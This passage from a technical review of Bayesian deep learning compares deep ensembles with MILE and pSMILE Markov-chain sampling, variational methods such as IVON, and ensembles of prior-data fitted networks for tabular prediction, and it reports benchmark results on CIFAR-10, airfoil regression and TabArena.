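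The evidence for language models is weaker in both directions. The DistilBERT ensembles gained almost nothing, and variational adapters matched or beat independent ones on small datasets. But each of these ensembles started from a single pre-trained network, and much of their deficit was overconfidence that temperature scaling might have corrected. Kim and colleagues found that separately pre-trained language models combine well, but they did not compare ensembles fine-tuned from several pre-trained networks with Bayesian adapters.

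Ensemble members could start from different publicly available models, which would require no new pre-training. Samplawski and colleagues tested adapters on both Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, but did not average the two models' predictions. Such an ensemble would have to store two complete models, and the weaker one could lower the average. Comparing this ensemble with BLoB, using the same compute per prediction and a tuned temperature for each, would test whether independent pre-training helps more than a better local posterior.

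## Markov chains started from several trained networks

A Gaussian fitted around a trained network only roughly matches the shape of its basin. A Markov chain can follow that shape more closely, but a chain started from random weights needs a huge amount of computation, as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) run on ResNet-20 showed. Bayesian deep ensembles instead train several networks in the ordinary way and then run a separate chain from each, so training finds the modes and the chains explore the region around each one. Emanuel Sommer, David Rügamer and their co-authors have developed this method in a series of papers since 2024 and report better predictions than plain deep ensembles on several tasks. In October 2026, however, a team that included both Sommer and Rügamer found that the chains added little to an ensemble of models for tabular data.

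### How the chains move

*bde* (Arvanitis, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for microcanonical Langevin ensembles (MILE), the 2025 version of the method. In its worked example, eight small networks, each with two hidden layers of 16 units, train for up to 1,000 epochs. A chain then starts from each network and takes 5,000 tuning steps followed by 200 more, of which the package keeps every tenth. Each prediction therefore averages over 8 × 20 = 160 weight settings.

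Like HMC, MILE treats the weights w as the position of a moving particle, but here the particle moves at constant speed and only its direction u changes:

dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [∇ log p(w | data) dt/(d − 1) + η dB]

Here d is the number of weights, dB is random noise, and η sets how quickly the noise randomizes the particle's direction. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of the push along u, so u always has length 1. Only the part of the gradient at right angles to the path bends it towards higher posterior probability. If the motion is computed exactly, the time the particle spends in a region is proportional to the region's posterior probability.

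As in HMC, finite steps introduce errors, which appear as changes in the particle's total energy. MILE tunes the step size to keep these errors small rather than correcting them by rejecting trajectories, which leaves a slight bias. Sommer and Rügamer argue that, with very many weights, the accept-or-reject test would reject most moves, and having so few distinct samples would cause more error than the test removes.

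### Sampling with small batches

MILE needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which is impractical for large datasets. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to small batches. A small batch gives the true gradient plus random noise, so they used that noise in place of the noise MILE deliberately adds to the direction of movement.

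They proved that, in the limit of small steps, this leaves the long-run distribution unchanged if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The noise in neural networks is usually uneven, which pulls the particle away from the correct distribution. Their correction keeps a running estimate σᵢ of the gradient noise for each weight and samples in the rescaled coordinates wᵢ′ = cσᵢwᵢ, where c is a constant. The noise then has about the same strength for every weight, although the correction ignores correlations between weights. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven, correlated noise, it reduced a measure of squared error in the sampled variances from 0.50 to 0.06.

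In larger networks, a single bad step could also throw the chain into a region of very high loss. Sommer and colleagues therefore track the usual size of the energy error. If a step's error falls in the highest 2% of the expected range, the chain returns to its previous position and resets its momentum. It also shrinks or enlarges its steps by 2% when errors are unusually large or small. Without the reset rule, an ensemble of chains on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level. Sommer and colleagues call the full method pSMILE, for preconditioned stochastic MILE.

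### Comparisons with deep ensembles

The largest tests used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. For ResNet-18, both methods started from eight trained networks. Each pSMILE chain ran for 5,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and kept every hundredth sample.

| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Forward passes | Accuracy | Test log-likelihood |
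|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 85.4% | −0.439 |
| One pSMILE chain | 100 | 88.6% | −0.355 |
| Eight networks | 8 | 90.0% | −0.303 |
| Eight pSMILE chains | 800 | 91.4% | −0.260 |

Sampling improved both the single network and the ensemble of eight. But eight plain networks beat one chain that used more than twelve times as many forward passes, so at a small test-time budget, adding networks helped more than running a chain.

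The 800 passes do not fully explain the lead of the eight chains. If the plain ensemble's loss follows the c + b/K curve from earlier experiments, the scores for one and eight networks imply that adding more networks would raise its score no higher than about −0.283. Sampling took about 10% longer than training, so the same total time would have trained about 17 networks, for which the curve gives −0.292. With this training recipe, running the chains was therefore a better use of the time than training more networks.

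Sommer and colleagues list a separate NLL for each method, 0.451 for the trained networks and 0.390 for the pSMILE samples, which appears to be the average loss of the individual weight settings. Subtracting the loss of the averaged prediction leaves a gain from averaging of 0.148 for the eight networks and 0.130 for the samples. If this reading is right, the chains helped by finding better networks than training had, without increasing the benefit from disagreement among them.

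The networks could certainly have been better. The smaller ResNet-20 that Seligmann and colleagues trained with a different recipe reached 92.5% on its own, more than all eight chains together. The chains might improve less on an ensemble of better-trained networks.

The vision transformer test used four networks for each method. The log-likelihood was −0.986 for the deep ensemble and −0.771 for pSMILE, with accuracies of 76.9% and 77.3%. Since the accuracies are so close, much of the gap in log-likelihood may come from overconfidence. Temperature scaling could have reduced this, but neither method used it. The pSMILE log-likelihood is the best result from four step sizes. The other three gave −0.893, −0.938 and −1.059, the last of which is worse than the deep ensemble's.

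The microcanonical dynamics may not be essential to these gains. Cyclical SGLD, the older sampler that raises and lowers its step size, did as well as pSMILE on CIFAR-10 (−0.258) and nearly as well on Imagenette (−0.782). On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, SGHMC, a version of HMC that uses small batches, slightly outperformed pSMILE when each used its best step size, with a perplexity of 4.26 against 4.30. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.) But pSMILE needed less tuning there, since at ten times that step size its perplexity was 4.45, while SGHMC's rose to 10.9.

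### Reusing the optimiser's statistics

Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, tried to avoid the warm-up phase. AdamW, the optimiser that trains the starting networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. These indicate which weights the loss is most sensitive to, but the usual procedure throws them away when sampling begins. Schlager and colleagues used them to set the masses in SGHMC, where each step moves the weights by

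w ← w + εM⁻¹r

with step size ε, momentum r and a diagonal matrix of masses M. A larger mass means a smaller step, so the chain moves more cautiously along sensitive weights. They also tried masses based on the final gradient alone. Averaging the masses within each layer made the sampler more stable.

With eight small ResNet-7 networks on CIFAR-10, the log-likelihood was −0.305 for the deep ensemble, −0.264 for SGHMC with equal masses, and −0.258 with masses from the final gradient. Most of the improvement came from sampling rather than from the choice of masses. The masses mattered more on a table of protein measurements, where the log-likelihood was −0.717 for the ensemble, −0.643 with equal masses, and −0.600 with masses from the averaged squared gradients. On the language model, equal masses worked best.

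A sampler that learned its masses during warm-up did worse than one using these fixed masses, scoring −0.294 on CIFAR-10. Schlager and colleagues found that its chains ended up with very similar masses regardless of their starting values, and suspect that this made the ensemble less diverse. They compared the masses but not the predictions, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Their plain ensemble also supports the suspicion about the ResNet-18 baseline. Its ResNet-7 members have 428,000 weights each and together were 90.2% accurate. The eight ResNet-18 networks have 26 times as many weights each, but together were 90.0% accurate.

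### One chain against 35 networks

Sommer and Rügamer argue in a May 2026 position paper that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training and is close to replacing simpler approximations. Their example is a regression task with 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, or about 700 weights. A deep ensemble needed 35 members to match the log-likelihood of one chain with 1,000 samples, and took longer to run on the same ten processor cores.

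The comparison holds running time roughly equal, but the chain needs about 29 times as many forward passes at test time, because it averages 1,000 weight settings per prediction and the ensemble averages 35. The chain's passes together take about 700,000 multiplications, enough for one pass through a network a thousand times larger, but the comparison includes no larger network.

The baseline could be weak here too. Arvanitis and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers of 16 units on the same dataset, without tuning. Their deep ensemble had a root-mean-square error of 0.365, compared with 0.256 for a random forest and 0.122 for the Bayesian deep ensemble. The deep ensemble did so much worse than the random forest that its networks may have been too small or poorly trained. Arvanitis and colleagues also say that Bayesian deep ensembles generally take more computation than methods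 based on optimisation, which fits poorly with the claim of equal computation.

Sommer and Rügamer support their position with a table of larger experiments, including the ResNet-18 and transformer results. In a third entry, for a network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10, the NLL falls from 0.56 to 0.31, but the baseline is stochastic weight averaging rather than a deep ensemble.

### Thinning and distilling the samples

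Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that prediction is the main practical obstacle. By their estimate, recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long per prediction as one network, even when ten processor cores share the work. Storage also grows, from 0.36 gigabytes for the eight starting ResNet-18 networks to 36 gigabytes for the 800 samples, which contain about 9 billion numbers at four bytes each.

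The usual remedy is thinning, which keeps every tenth or hundredth sample. Successive samples from a chain are similar, so dropping most of them may do little harm to the average prediction. Sommer and Rügamer nonetheless advise against thinning because it ignores how useful each sample is and because different tasks need different numbers of samples. For example, if 1% of the posterior's weight settings predict a dangerous outcome, ten independent samples would miss all of them 90% of the time, while 1,000 would include about ten.

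They recommend saving most samples to disk, since storage is cheap, and compressing the collection afterwards. Compression could mean choosing a small weighted subset of the samples or training a generative model to produce new weight settings. They propose both as research directions and call for shared collections of samples to test them on, so it isn't yet known how much compression would reduce accuracy.

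Keeping one sample from each of the eight ResNet-18 chains would test whether the chains mainly find better networks. If they do, this small set should retain much of the improvement with only eight forward passes, the same number as the plain ensemble. Sommer and colleagues report scores only for the larger collections.

### Prior-data fitted networks

TabPFN, one of the competitors in the airfoil benchmark, had an error of 0.136 without training on the task. It is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a transformer trained in advance to approximate Bayesian prediction on tables. Its developers generate a huge number of artificial datasets from a prior, a program that creates random relationships between columns. For each dataset, the network receives some labelled rows, called the context, and learns to predict the labels of others. On a real task, it receives the user's whole training table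 as context and returns class probabilities in one forward pass, without changing its weights.

Let p be a possible relationship between the inputs x and the label y, and let D be the context. The prediction with the lowest expected loss over the artificial datasets is the Bayesian average

π(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x) Π(dp | x, D)

where Π(dp | x, D) is the posterior over relationships. This integral runs over ways the data could have arisen, and the PFN approximates it with a single set of weights. Which weights pre-training finds is a separate source of uncertainty, and an ensemble of PFNs addresses that one.

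*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (October 2026) first checked how close PFNs come to π. The integral is intractable for the priors used in practice, so the researchers used a simpler prior in which a small random neural network produces the labels. They approximated the correct answer for each task with 24 MILE chains. The PFN's predictions were very close to it on average. The remaining error was concentrated on a few inputs near the boundary between classes. With 1,024 or more context rows, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the error.

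### Shared and removable error

Without a reference for π, one can still compare several PFNs. Let A(q) be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to a network's predictions q. For K networks q₁ to q_K with average prediction q̄, the log-loss identity behind ensembling gives

(1/K) Σₖ A(qₖ) = A(q̄) + E[log q̄(y) − (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ(y)]

The first term on the right is the error the networks share, which averaging does not remove. Averaging can remove the second term, which researchers can estimate from artificial data without knowing π.

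Suppose the correct probability of a class is 0.7 and two networks predict 0.5 and 0.8. Their errors average 0.055, but their mean prediction, 0.65, has an error of only 0.006. Averaging the predictions removes about 90% of the error because one is too low and the other is too high. If the networks instead predict 0.8 and 0.9, both too high, their errors average 0.091 and their mean prediction has an error of 0.072, so averaging removes only about a fifth of the error.

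Developers can generate as much artificial data as they like to pre-train PFNs, but in a test with small versions of TabICLv2, an open PFN, more data did not eliminate disagreement between independently trained copies. The test used four copies, trained with different random seeds and different artificial datasets. The part of the error due to limited data kept falling, roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Disagreement fell quickly at first but levelled off after about 10,000 datasets. With far more data, the share of test rows on which two copies of a 2-million-weight model chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%.

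Larger models agreed somewhat more. On real tables, the disagreement rate was 7.5% for models with 1.5 million weights and 5.9% for models with 9 million. The researchers think the remaining disagreement is on inputs that are rare under the prior. Such inputs contribute so little to the training loss that further pre-training hardly changes the models' predictions on them.

### Gains from ensembles, variational learning and chains

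The paper compared three ways of averaging over PFN weights. The first was an ordinary deep ensemble. The second was IVON, which fits a mean-field Gaussian during training and sets each weight's variance from a running estimate of the curvature. The third started a pSMILE chain from every ensemble member and kept ten samples from each chain.

The table shows the percentage improvement in test log-likelihood on 30 real classification datasets from the TabArena benchmark. Each ensemble had eight members, except the ensemble of the largest model, which had four.

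| Weights per model | Context rows | Ensemble, over its average member | IVON, 8 samples, over its mean | IVON, 64 samples, over its mean | Chains, over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1,000 | +3.10% | +2.38% | +2.48% | +0.27% |
| 2 million | 1,000 | +2.89% | +0.52% | +0.65% | +0.37% |
| 7.5 million | 1,000 | +2.67% | +0.42% | +0.44% | +0.07% |
| 9 million | 1,000 | +1.69% | +0.23% | +0.18% | +0.27% |
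| 1.5 million | 10,000 | +2.65% | −0.13% | −0.24% | +0.35% |
| 2 million | 10,000 | +2.56% | −0.14% | −0.04% | +0.42% |
| 7.5 million | 10,000 | +2.82% | −0.31% | −0.14% | +0.08% |
| 9 million | 10,000 | +1.81% | −0.13% | −0.06% | +0.32% |

The models were pre-trained on tables of at most 1,024 rows, and the lower half of the results table covers inputs with more rows than that. Ensembles helped about as much on these larger inputs as on those within the training range, but sampling from IVON no longer helped, with either 8 or 64 samples.

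With eight samples, IVON needed as many forward passes as an eight-member ensemble, and its training was comparable. For the smallest model, IVON trained for 300,000 steps, while the eight ensemble members trained for at most 144,000 in total. A smaller budget therefore doesn't explain IVON's weaker results. However, the percentages have different baselines, because IVON's mean may be a better or worse network than an average ensemble member.

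Sampling helped so little because a network sampled at random from IVON's posterior was worse than the mean, and averaging many samples did little more than make up for this. Results on a second collection, 170 classification datasets from the TALENT benchmark, show the pattern. For the smallest model, the log-likelihood was −0.4464 with the mean, −0.4558 with one random sample, −0.4493 with eight and −0.4489 with 64. For the largest, the scores were −0.4338, −0.4360, −0.4332 and −0.4329.

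The last column of the table shows how much chains improve on an ensemble that already has most of the gain from averaging, not how much a chain would improve a single PFN. The chains needed ten times as many forward passes as the ensemble. The improvements were statistically significant except for the 7.5-million-weight model. Another sampler, the SGHMC variant that adapts its own masses, gave no reliable gain despite an extensive search for good settings. For the 2-million-weight model, it lowered the log-likelihood by 0.64% with 1,000 context rows and 1.12% with 10,000.

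### A full-size ensemble and the official model

The researchers also pre-trained eight full-size TabICLv2 models with 27.5 million weights each, using about a quarter of the official number of training steps. They tested only plain ensembles at this size. The ensemble outperformed its average member on all 38 TabArena classification datasets and its best member on 27. On TALENT, its log-likelihood was 0.8% better than the average member's after each of three training stages, so further training improved the members without making their predictions agree. Four members gave about 85% of the gain from eight, close to the 86% that a c + b/K curve predicts.

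The models disagreed more on datasets unlike those from the prior, such as tables with hundreds of columns or with test rows from a later period. The median divergence between their predictions was about four times as high on these datasets as on ordinary ones.

On TabArena's Elo scale, which rates models by pairwise comparisons, single members scored between 1460 and 1514, and the ensemble scored 1552. The official model scored 1575, but its lead over the ensemble is within the margin of error. Training the eight members in parallel takes about 0.37 times as long as training the official model but uses about three times as many processor hours. The ensemble also needs eight times as much computation per prediction, so one model trained for longer is the better choice at a fixed test-time budget.

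### Why the chains helped in one setting and hardly in the other

pSMILE improved the log-likelihood by 14% for the ResNet-18 ensemble and 22% for the transformer ensemble, but by at most 0.42% for PFNs on the same scale. Model size alone cannot explain this difference, because both image networks were larger than any PFN in the sampling experiments.

The quality of the starting networks is a more likely reason. The image networks were trained repeatedly on a limited set of images, and some were far from the best available for their task. A chain can lower the loss of individual networks like these by moving them away from an overfitted solution. The PFNs were trained on new artificial datasets throughout, and the researchers kept the weights with the lowest validation loss, so there was little overfitting for a chain to correct.

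The amount of data also affects how wide the posterior is. With 1,503 airfoil measurements, many different weight settings remain plausible, and a chain can find useful variety among them. A PFN has no natural limit on its training data. As the number of artificial datasets M grows, the ordinary posterior shrinks towards the weights with the lowest loss, and there is nothing left to sample. The researchers therefore used a tempered posterior,

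p(w | data) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) p(w)

where L is the average training loss and β replaces M. The width of this distribution is a tuning choice. For IVON, the best β was 1.9 million for the smallest model and 19 million for the largest. A higher β makes the Gaussian narrower, which may be part of the reason why sampling helped the larger models less. For the chains, they set the temperature to 0.01, which also keeps samples close to the starting network.

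Finally, the PFN chains were short, at 3,000 to 4,000 gradient evaluations each, or between about a tenth and a fifth of the maximum number of training steps for one ensemble member. The ResNet-18 chains ran for longer than the training that preceded them. Longer chains might have produced more varied PFNs, though the chains that moved further with the adaptive SGHMC sampler made predictions worse.
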